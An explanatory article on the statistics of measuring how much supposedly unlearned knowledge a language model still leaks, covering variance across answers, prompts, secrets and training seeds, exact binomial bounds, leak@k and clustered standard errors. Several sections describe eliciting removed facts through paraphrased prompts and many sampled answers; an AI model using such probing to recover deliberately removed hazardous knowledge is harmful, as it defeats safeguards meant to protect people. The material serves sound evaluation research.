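# Statistical uncertainty in measuring knowledge removal from language models

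## What a leakage rate measures and where its uncertainty comes from

Language models sometimes learn things from their training text that developers later want to remove, such as a private person's address, a copyrighted passage, or a recipe for a dangerous pathogen. Retraining a large model without the offending text usually costs too much, so developers try to remove the knowledge from the finished model. They then test the model with questions, and the leakage rate is the share of answers that still reveal the knowledge. A tester can use only a limited number of questions and models, and a second tester with other questions and another copy of the model would get a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval quantifies this variation. How wide the interval should be depends heavily on what the tester wants the rate to describe.

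### Taking a fact out of a model

Unlearning changes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that the model no longer shows chosen knowledge. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) describes the task with two sets of examples. The model should stop answering the questions in the forget set and perform as well as before on those in the retain set.

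Ablation disables or overwrites chosen internal parts of the model while it runs. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies a part's output by zero at every position in the text and leaves the learned parameters unchanged. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also tries replacing the output with its average, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that harms the model's performance least. Researchers often ablate a part to find out what it does, but ablation can also be used to remove knowledge. *SAEBench* (2025) forces selected internal features to negative values whenever they become active, then checks how many questions about dangerous biology the model still gets right.

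*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used the model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. Since Montenegro does not exist, no model could have learned this fact earlier. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these questions and answers, meaning they trained the finished model a little further. Its score for word overlap with the right answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98, so the model had now learned the invented facts.

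Suppose the model must forget Montenegro, one of the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set. An unlearning method works on the 20 questions about Montenegro. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training objective to make the right answers less likely. Another trains the model to reply that it does not know. The tester then asks about Montenegro's genre again, perhaps in different words, and checks whether the reply mentions historical fiction.

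To show what complete removal would look like, Maini and colleagues fine-tune another copy of the original model on the retain set alone, so it is never trained on anything about Montenegro. This retrained model may still produce "historical fiction" now and then, because the genre is common. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case, in which a news article gave 669 as the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article produced gibberish as its single likeliest reply, but the most revealing of 64 random replies contained 669. A leakage rate of zero can therefore be a stricter standard than retraining without the data.

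The test also needs a leak detector, a rule or grader that decides whether an answer reveals the secret. Scholten and colleagues write it as a function h that gives each answer a value from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak). Many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. It can easily score a wrong answer above a correct one. The reference answer about Montenegro has ten words, and an answer that copies the sentence but ends in "Romance" matches eight of them, while the correct reply "Historical novels" matches only one. Other detectors compare meanings numerically, test whether the answer implies the true one, or use a second language model as a judge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors with human verdicts on 360 queries and found that ROUGE-L agreed poorly with them, while a language-model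 judge agreed almost perfectly. From here on, the detector outputs only 1 (leak) or 0 (no leak).

### Four things that vary

Take M model instances, each the product of one complete run of the procedure under study. Ask each of them about S secrets, with P prompts per secret and A answers per prompt. The measured leakage rate is the average of all the detector's verdicts:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{M\,S\,P\,A}\sum_{m}\sum_{s}\sum_{p}\sum_{a} h_{mspa}$$

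The true rate is the same average over every model instance, secret, prompt and answer that the claim covers. The measured rate differs from the true rate by an amount that depends on chance at all four levels.

One source of uncertainty in a leakage rate is randomness in the model's answers. A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a prompt always gets the same reply. Sampled decoding draws the token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Suppose the secret is that Montenegro's genre is historical fiction, and after unlearning the model gives romance a 60% probability and historical fiction 30%. Greedy decoding never leaks the secret, but sampled decoding leaks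 it about three times in ten. Leakage on a single prompt is therefore a probability, and repeated answers can bound it, while one sampled answer is only one draw. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) treats letting one answer stand for a prompt as a statistical error in its own right.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling answers, but it is a poor way to reduce uncertainty, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with a true-or-false test. In the example, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of a score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling the answer. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into a certain success and every other one into a certain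 failure. This removes the 1/6 but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Averaging K sampled answers to each question reduces the variance to 1/12 + 1/(6K). The 1/12 remains however large K is, because it comes from the choice of questions.

Greedy decoding can also shift the average score. In Miller's second example, the probabilities range from 1/3 to 1, and greedy decoding raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. For an unlearned model, the shift will often make the unlearning method look more effective than it is, because greedy decoding picks only the most probable token at each step and so misses less probable leaks.

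**Prompts.** A model may fail to answer one wording of a question but answer another. Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each question, also tried them with unrelated questions placed in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every version failed. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was as much as 43% higher by this measure than when each question was asked once. Their figure is a worst case over prompts, as *Leak@k* is over k answers, so both are at least as high as the average over the same replies.

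Even an average depends on the mix of prompts. *Cascade* (2026) tests 400 questions from TOFU with 11 prompts each: the original question, one paraphrase, three prompts that approach the fact indirectly, three that give part of it as a clue, and three that press for it openly. The reported score weights these five types equally, so the original question accounts for a fifth of the score but only one in eleven answers. A plain average of the 4,400 answers would generally give a different score.

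**Secrets.** Some facts are harder to remove than others. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, in which one group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn where people worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when given the beginning of a biography to complete, that model named the right employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group. They found a similar effect of frequency with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. A tester who happens to pick obscure secrets will therefore tend to report a lower leakage rate than one who picks famous ones.

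**Model instances.** Training starts from random parameter values and takes its examples in random order, both fixed by a training seed. Many unlearning methods add randomness of their own, fixed by an unlearning seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers commonly repeat the unlearning several times from one trained model. Such repeats cannot show how the result would change with another trained model. Some unlearning methods always give the same result from the same trained model, as does switching off a fixed list of parts. In these cases, all the variation between instances comes from training.

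That variation can be large even when nothing else changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the questions fixed, used greedy decoding, and changed only the fine-tuning seed. The variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. That experiment did not involve unlearning, but *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with four seeds. The runs stayed close together for the first few steps and drifted apart as unlearning continued.

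### Intervals, clusters and a bootstrap by hand

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data, and the 95% describes the method of calculation. If many teams repeated the whole study and each applied the method to their own data, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate. Coverage is the share that actually do. For yes-or-no results, the textbook method, which Miller gives, extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate L, where the standard error is √(L(1 − L)/n) and n is the number of answers.

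The recipe treats all n answers as independent, but in a leakage test they seldom are. If the model can still produce Montenegro's genre, it will probably do so under several prompts. Answers about the same secret form a cluster, a group of results with a common source, and ten of them carry less information than ten answers about ten different secrets. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.44 when the calculation treated every question as independent and 1.34 when it accounted for shared passages.

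Collecting more answers does not fix a method of calculating uncertainty that leaves out a source of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated tests whose true result was known. The simple interval contained the true result less often as the number of test items grew, because the interval narrowed while the error from the choice of prompt wording and judge stayed the same size.

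The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a special formula for each layout. It treats the observed units as a stand-in for the population, redraws the same number of them with replacement, recomputes the rate, and repeats this many times. With three secrets a person can go through every possible redraw. Say that one model answered ten prompts about each of the secrets A, B and C, and that A leaked 0 times, B once and C 5 times. That makes 6 leaks in 30 answers, or 20%. Three draws from three secrets can fall out in 27 equally likely ways:

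| Secrets drawn | Number of ways | Leaks in 30 answers | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A, A, B | 3 | 1 | 3.3% |
| A, B, B | 3 | 2 | 6.7% |
| B, B, B | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| A, A, C | 3 | 5 | 16.7% |
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| B, B, C | 3 | 7 | 23.3% |
| A, C, C | 3 | 10 | 33.3% |
| B, C, C | 3 | 11 | 36.7% |
| C, C, C | 1 | 15 | 50% |

A common way to get a 95% interval is to cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the redrawn rates. Here each of the 27 possible redraws makes up 3.7% of the total, so none is cut and the interval runs from 0% to 50%. The textbook formula, which treats the 30 answers as independent, gives roughly 6% to 34%. The bootstrap interval is wider because it keeps each secret's ten answers together, so secret C can turn up three times or not at all. With only three secrets, the bootstrap interval can't be relied on for 95% coverage. If none of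 the three had leaked, every redraw would have given exactly zero.

### Fixed units and sampled units

Redrawing A, B and C makes sense only if they stand for other secrets like them. If someone asked for the removal of these three facts and no others, a redraw that contains C three times describes a situation that cannot arise. The tester can still redraw the ten prompts within each secret, since users will word their questions in ways that nobody tried. That bootstrap gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for a claim about these three secrets, while redrawing the secrets in the same data gives about 12 for a claim about secrets like them.

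In 1973, Clark described what psychologists now call the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers test people on a particular list of words, treat the list as fixed, and then draw conclusions about language in general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the same warning to tests of language models. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the selection of the questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

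Treating questions as fixed is sometimes right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Anyone who cares only about those questions needs to measure only the variation between answers. A request to delete 20 named facts is similar in that the facts are fixed. But if a developer claims more broadly that a method removes facts of this kind, the 20 facts become a sample. They then need to resemble a random draw from the facts the claim covers, and no calculation on the answers can guarantee that they do. Given what Krishnan and colleagues found about frequency, a test on facts about 20 obscure authors would reveal little about how well the method removes facts about a head of state.

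The same choice applies to model instances. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes conclusions about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. A company that has released one model can treat it as fixed, because its users will use only that model. But when a paper recommends an unlearning method, the recommendation applies to models that other people have yet to make. Sellam and colleagues released 25 versions of the language model BERT, trained with different seeds, so that researchers could resample models as well as test examples.

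| Claim | Model instances | Secrets | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| This released model no longer reveals these 20 facts | fixed | fixed | sampled |
| This released model no longer reveals facts of this kind | fixed | sampled | sampled |
| This method removes these 20 facts from whatever model it makes | sampled | fixed | sampled |
| This method removes facts of this kind | sampled | sampled | sampled |

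Answers vary by chance in every row when the model samples its replies. Prompts could also count as fixed if a product accepts only a preset list of questions, but people who chat with a model write their own prompts.

Researchers differ on which units they treat as sampled and which as fixed. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as sampled and models as fixed, because evaluators pick their models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. Lanyon and colleagues want many models, by which they mean interchangeable runs of one procedure. The two positions are compatible because Messing is referring to particular named systems. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) offers a usable test for training data: a researcher may treat it as fixed on the assumption that everyone else using the method will train on exactly the same data.

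Testing more prompts on a single instance cannot show how much results vary between instances. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. All its unlearning runs used the same training seed. The paper reports bootstrap intervals over the unlearning targets, does not present them as variation across seeds, and lists sensitivity to the seed as an open limitation.

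### An example with 800 answers

A small invented study shows how the four levels fit together. A team trains a model and unlearns 20 secrets from it, then repeats the whole procedure with new seeds until it has 4 model instances. The team writes 10 separate prompts for each secret, so the third prompt about one secret has nothing in common with the third prompt about another. All four models receive the same 200 prompts and give one sampled answer to each. The layout is similar to the one in *Cascade*, but smaller and with more than one model. The leak detector finds 40 leaks in the 800 answers, a leakage rate of 5%.

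How far the 5% can be trusted depends on how the 40 leaks are distributed across secrets and models. They could be spread evenly, with two for each secret and ten for each model. They could all come from one secret that every model leaked under every prompt, since 4 models times 10 prompts is 40. Or one model could have produced all 40 and the other three none. These outcomes would mean very different things to someone who wants the 20 secrets removed from one of the four models, or to someone deciding whether to use the method on a fifth.

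## Mathematical bounds from repeated answers to one prompt

In the example with 800 answers, each model answered each prompt once. If the team instead samples n answers from one model to one prompt, with fixed decoding settings and a fresh conversation for each answer, only the model's random choice of words varies. Probability theory then gives upper bounds on leakage that need no assumptions about how the model works inside.

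When a model answers one prompt repeatedly under the same settings, every answer leaks with the same probability p. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) defines p as the share of all possible random draws that end in a leak. One leaked answer proves only that p is above zero. Showing that p is small takes many answers.

### Bounds from a count of leaks

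The number of leaks S among n independent answers follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of seeing s leaks or fewer is

$$P(S \le s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

This probability falls as p rises. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, from 1934, is the value of p at which this probability equals α, where α is 5% for a 95% bound. The bound fails when it lies below the true p, which happens for all counts from zero up to some number t. Since the true p is higher than the bound for t, the probability of t or fewer leaks is less than 5%, so the bound fails at most 5% of the time.

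Software usually computes the bound as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s. This works because each answer can be modeled as leaking when a uniform random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Then s or fewer answers leak exactly when the (s + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p, and that number follows this beta distribution.

If 3 of 100 answers about Montenegro mention historical fiction, the 95% upper bound on p is 7.6%. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval splits the 5% error probability between its two ends and runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. The textbook formula gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative values and has an upper limit that is too low.

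The Wilson interval repairs the textbook formula by calculating the standard error from each candidate p instead of from the observed share L. It contains every p that lies within z standard errors of L, with z = 1.96 for 95%:

$$\frac{L + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{L(1-L)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 3 leaks in 100 answers, the 95% Wilson interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. Clopper-Pearson coverage never drops below 95%, and it is usually higher because leaks come in whole numbers. Wilson coverage is closer to 95% on average but can fall below it. After 100 clean answers, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.6%, yet a prompt that leaks just over 2.6% of the time gives 100 clean answers in 7% of tests. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates how much longer the intervals are, and how much larger the samples must be, with the exact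 Clopper-Pearson method. The exact bound is usually worth these drawbacks when the claim is that a secret is gone.

### When no answer leaks

If all the answers are clean, the textbook interval shrinks to the single point zero. The exact bound is simple to derive. A prompt with leak probability p gives n clean answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

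Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05 = 2.996, rounded, as a worked solution from the University of Helsinki shows. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for this error, according to notes from the University of York, so its upper end is nearer 3.7/n.

To bound p below 1%, a tester needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05. That takes 299 clean answers, since 298 fall just short. A single leak makes the requirement much heavier:

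| 95% upper bound on p | Answers needed with no leak | Answers needed with one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to fix n in advance. If the tester plans 299 answers but adds 174 more whenever exactly one of them leaks, to try to meet the requirement for one leak, a prompt that leaks exactly 1% of the time passes in 7.6% of tests instead of 5%.

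The same algebra gives a lower bound on the success rate for knowledge the model should keep. If the model answers a retained question correctly n times out of n, its success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) gives simpler approximations to this bound.

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities may not need to sample at all. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced a way to compute the probability of one exact continuation under a stated decoding scheme, using one query per string. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses the same approach. The probability is a product of token probabilities, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*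 (2026) converts it into the number of draws needed to produce the string at least once with a chosen probability. A string with probability 1% again needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of appearing, because the equation is the same. The calculation has no sampling error, but it covers only one wording. For Montenegro, it would miss all other sentences that mention historical fiction, so it gives a lower limit on leakage.

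### Four bounds for unlearned models

Scholten and colleagues built a framework that uses such bounds to test unlearned models. A tester samples n answers to a question, scores each with the detector h, and computes one of four bounds from the scores. In their experiments, they generally used 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, so each bound holds with 99% confidence. They set top-p to 0.9, meaning the model drew each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

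**The binary leakage bound** is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. Scholten and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama-2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

A high bound can mean either that the model leaks or that the tester collected too few answers. Here, 1,024 answers are enough, because the bound would be 0.45% if none of them leaked and passes 10% only when roughly 80 do. However, the 38% has no retrained reference model to compare against, and some of the matches may be guesses or ordinary words that happen to be keywords.

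**The general leakage bound** handles graded detectors such as ROUGE-L. Let F(x) be the probability that an answer scores x or less, and Fₙ(x) the share of the n sampled answers that do. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed curve can rise above the true one at any point:

$$P\left(\sup_x \,[F_n(x) - F(x)] > \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to α gives ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). With confidence 1 − α, the probability that the next answer scores above x is at most 1 − Fₙ(x) + ε, for every x at once.

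With 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, ε is 4.7 percentage points. Even if no answer scores above x, the bound on the probability of such a score is 4.7%, about ten times the binary bound for the same data. But this general bound still holds if the tester chooses the threshold after seeing the scores. A tester who can set the threshold in advance will get a tighter bound by counting every score above it as a leak and using Clopper-Pearson. With no leaks, Clopper-Pearson needs 299 answers to reach a 1% bound at 95% confidence, compared with 14,979 for the general bound.

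**The expectation bound** limits the average score. For a score X between 0 and 1, the mean equals 1 minus the area under F. Scholten and colleagues cut the range into K steps at points τ₀ = 0 to τ_K = 1 and replace F by the lowest curve the data allow:

$$E[X] \le 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} (\tau_{i+1} - \tau_i)\,(F_n(\tau_i) - \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With fine steps, this upper limit is the sample mean plus ε, where ε is 5.1 percentage points for 1,024 answers. The paper gives the limit a confidence of 1 − 2α, though its proof supports at least 1 − α. In their slides, Scholten and colleagues plot the bound for sample sizes from 64 to about 262,000, over which ε shrinks from 20 percentage points to 0.3.

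**The standard deviation bound** is there because a low average can hide rare but complete leaks. It uses the same steps. Within step i, let ηᵢ be the largest possible squared distance between a score and the mean, given that the mean lies somewhere between its own lower and upper bounds. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) \le \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \eta_i\,[F(\tau_{i+1}) - F(\tau_i)]$$

Because F in the sum is unknown, Scholten and colleagues regroup the terms so that each F(τᵢ) appears once, then replace each one with Fₙ(τᵢ) + ε or Fₙ(τᵢ) − ε, whichever makes the total larger. For quick checks during development, they suggest the sample mean plus two sample standard deviations, which comes with no guarantee.

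On TOFU they tested the small model Phi-1.5. The average greedy ROUGE-L score on the forget set was 0.32 for gradient ascent and 0.22 for negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model. For gradient ascent, the average over sampled answers matched the greedy score, but the standard deviation was considerable. They also plotted the scores of 1,024 answers to a single question and found that methods with identical greedy scores had quite different distributions. Their own method adds a penalty to NPO that makes answers to forget-set questions less varied, and for the plotted question it removed the high-scoring tail. This single question illustrates the bounds but is too little evidence to rank the methods. The bounds also don't limit how often the model reveals the fact, because ROUGE-L can score an answer with the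 wrong genre above one with the right genre.

### The worst of k answers

A user who doesn't get the removed information from one answer can ask again. If each answer independently leaks it with probability p, at least one of k answers leaks it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, this is 9.6% with ten answers and 72% with 128.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a metric, leak@k, which is the expected highest score among k independent answers. With a yes-or-no detector it is simply the probability of at least one leak. A tester could estimate it by sampling k answers and keeping the highest score, which is right on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues sample 200 answers and average over every possible choice of k from among them. If c of the n answers leak, the share of choices with at least one leak is

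$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For graded scores they sort the answers from lowest score s₍₁₎ to highest s₍ₙ₎, set s₍₀₎ = 0, and add up the steps:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(s_{(j)} - s_{(j-1)}\right)\left(1 - \binom{j-1}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)$$

The leak@k estimate for a single question is imprecise when leaks are rare. With n = 200 and k = 128, it is 0% after no leaks, 64% after one and 87% after two. These errors largely cancel when averaged over many questions, but an estimate of 0% for one question is weak evidence that the model will not leak. After 200 answers without a leak, p could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which would make leak@128 85%.

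If n answers contain no leak, the chance of a leak in the next k answers is at most 1 − 0.05^(k/n), with 95% confidence. When k equals n, this bound is 95%, so a clean test rules out almost nothing about an equally long period of use. The high bound does not mean that a leak is likely. If each answer leaks with probability p, the chance that n clean answers are followed by a leak in the next n is x(1 − x), where x = (1 − p)ⁿ, and this never exceeds 1/4. To bound the chance of a leak in 128 future answers at 5%, the tester would need 7,476 clean answers.

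Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the metric to 400 TOFU questions with the model Llama-3.2-1B. The detector was a second model that judged whether an answer implied the true one. With temperature and top-p both at 1, leak@k came out as follows:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
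| NPO with the penalty on varied answers | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to forget looks too strong for this benchmark. The retrained reference model, which never saw the facts, still "leaks" on 62% of questions in 128 tries, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK, two other published methods, both score lower. Lucky guesses explain part of the 62%, and detector errors may explain more. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers would by itself produce a leak@128 of 72%.

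In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) uses a similar reference to test deletion from an assistant's conversation memory. Ramesh samples up to 200 answers to each of 18 questions and compares the memory after deletion with one that never stored the records.

The table also shows that leak@k cannot be calculated from the average leakage rate. If every question leaked at the retrained model's average rate of 16.9%, almost all of them would leak within 128 answers. The actual figure is 62% because some questions leak often and others hardly ever. For the same reason, the ranking of the methods can change with k. For example, LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with one answer but more with 128.

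Greedy decoding and sampling can give similar average leakage rates but different results on individual questions. For NPO, 19% of questions leaked under greedy decoding, and the average over sampled answers was 20.5%. With sampling, however, questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked 10.7% of the time, while those that had leaked did so only 62.4% of the time. Greedy decoding also did not consistently understate leakage. For four of the six unlearning methods in this comparison, it gave a slightly higher average than sampling.

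The penalty on varied answers, which had looked good on Scholten and colleagues' single question, did not help here. The two tests used different models, detectors and top-p settings, and Reisizadeh and colleagues describe only the penalty, without the temperature adjustment that originally went with it. Their own method, RULE-GradDiff, repeatedly samples the model's answers to the forget-set questions and trains against those that leak. It was trained and tested with the same questions and detector, so its 4.1% may not carry over to other questions or detectors.

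A stability check repeated the measurement 25 times with new random answers. The standard deviation was 0.1 percentage points at k = 1 and 0.7 at k = 128. The caption names RULE-GradDiff, but the averages match those of plain GradDiff, an older method. Whichever method it was, all 25 repeats used one model and one list of questions, so these small standard deviations reflect only the randomness of the answers.

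The questions in MUSE-News are about BBC news articles, and the reference answers are a few keywords. The score was the share of those keywords that an answer contained. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-2-7B's leak@k rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128. Before unlearning, the values were 0.38 and 0.97. However, a model can easily produce a short answer by chance, and the bus route number that a retrained model produced is one of this benchmark's reference answers.

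The worst of k answers is harder to interpret on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, because random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. With RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, leakage grew with k when sampling was highly random. Guessing among options cannot fully explain this, because the same pattern appeared when the model wrote free answers and a language model graded them. With NPO, the result stayed at 26% for every k, near the 25% expected by chance. When offered a fifth option of not knowing, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, and its free answers were often gibberish.

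### One prompt, one setting, many questions

A bound from repeated answers applies only to the model, prompt and decoding settings that produced them. On TOFU, for example, leakage hardly grew with k at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it grew clearly at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. At top-p 0.2, the model can pick only the most likely token whenever that token has at least 20% of the probability, so sampling is nearly greedy. Likewise, a bound from a test at top-p 0.9 gives no guarantee for users who sample at top-p 1.

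When a study tests many questions, some of its bounds may fail. Each 99% bound can fail up to 1% of the time, so up to four failures are expected among 400 bounds. If each failed exactly 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 400 would hold in only 2% of studies. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of questions, which keeps the chance of any failure at or below α. With 1,024 clean answers to each of 400 questions, the correction raises the bound on each question only from 0.45% to 1.03%. A tester needs 299 clean answers to be 95% confident that the rate for one question is below 1%, and 895 per question to be 95% confident that all 400 rates are below 1%.

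Scholten and colleagues describe no such correction for their Harry Potter questions. It would have raised every bound, so the share above 10% would still have been at least 38%. The correction matters more for a claim that every question is safe.

A claim about the average over a fixed list of questions needs no correction. If a model answers each of 400 questions once without a leak, its average leakage rate over those questions is at most 0.75% with 95% confidence, even if the rate differs between questions. The model could still leak nearly every time on one of them. When zero leaks are observed across sampled secrets or models, the sample size is the number of secrets or models.

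Feng and Stiller point out that results on some prompts do not establish a bound for untested ones. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, therefore ask each question in several similar wordings and sample several answers to each. The binomial bounds do not hold for the pooled answers if the claim is about wordings in general. Suppose a tenth of all wordings always leak and the rest never do. Ten random wordings with 100 answers each will produce 1,000 clean answers 35% of the time. The rule of three will then give an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%.

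## Resampling models, secrets and prompts

The 800 answers in the invented study come from only four models and concern 20 secrets. Answers that share a secret or a model tend to agree, so the binomial formulas greatly underestimate the error in the study's overall average.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) compares a model answering prompts to a person in a reading experiment. One person who reads 40 sentences produces 40 observations but is still one person, and one model that answers 40 prompts in a session is still one model. Biologists and psychologists call it pseudoreplication when a researcher analyzes such observations as if they were independent.

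### Clustered standard errors

The simplest case is one model and several secrets, with several prompts about each. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(h_{ic} - \hat{L})(h_{jc} - \hat{L})}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of answers, h is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and c indexes the secrets, which are the clusters. Each product compares two answers about the same secret. It is positive when both leaked or neither did, so agreement within secrets raises the clustered standard error. The formula omits products for answers about different secrets because it assumes that the secrets are independent draws.

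Nearly the same calculation can be done more quickly by hand. The three secrets from the first section leaked 0, 1 and 5 times in ten answers each. At the average rate of 20%, each would have leaked twice, so the differences are −2, −1 and +3, and their squares add up to 14. Dividing by 30² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 7.3 if all 30 answers were independent. Redrawing the three secrets with the bootstrap also gives 12.5, because the two calculations are algebraically identical when clusters are of equal size. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library with a function that redraws whole clusters in this way.

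The formula simplifies when every cluster has the same size m. Let σ_b² be the variance between clusters and σ_w² the variance within them. The average over b clusters then has variance (mσ_b² + σ_w²)/(mb). The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), and substituting it gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{L}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{mb}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

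The fraction is the variance that mb independent answers would give, and the factor in brackets is the design effect. When ρ is 0, the design effect is 1, so clustering doesn't increase the variance. The design effect reaches m when ρ is 1, because all answers about a secret are then the same and extra prompts about it add no information.

Values of ρ in between are common. MGSM tests a model on 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, so its layout resembles ten prompts for each of 250 secrets. For an Anthropic model, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 percentage points when accounting for clustering and 0.86 without. Squaring the ratio of these errors gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.28. The 2,500 answers therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

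Each additional prompt per secret adds less information than the one before. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect, and it cannot exceed b/ρ, where b is the number of secrets. With 20 secrets and a ρ of 0.34, ten prompts per secret are equivalent to 49 independent answers in total, and a million would be equivalent to 59.

### Nested and crossed units

When a study tests several models, each answer belongs to two clusters, one for its secret and one for its model. How to resample them depends on whether the models share secrets or each has its own.

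Units are nested when each one belongs to a single larger unit. In the invented study, the team wrote ten prompts specifically for each secret, so prompts are nested within secrets. Units are crossed when every unit of one kind is paired with every unit of the other. All four models answered questions about all 20 secrets, so models and secrets are crossed, and the results form a table with 4 rows and 20 columns. Each of the 80 cells holds one model's ten answers about one secret.

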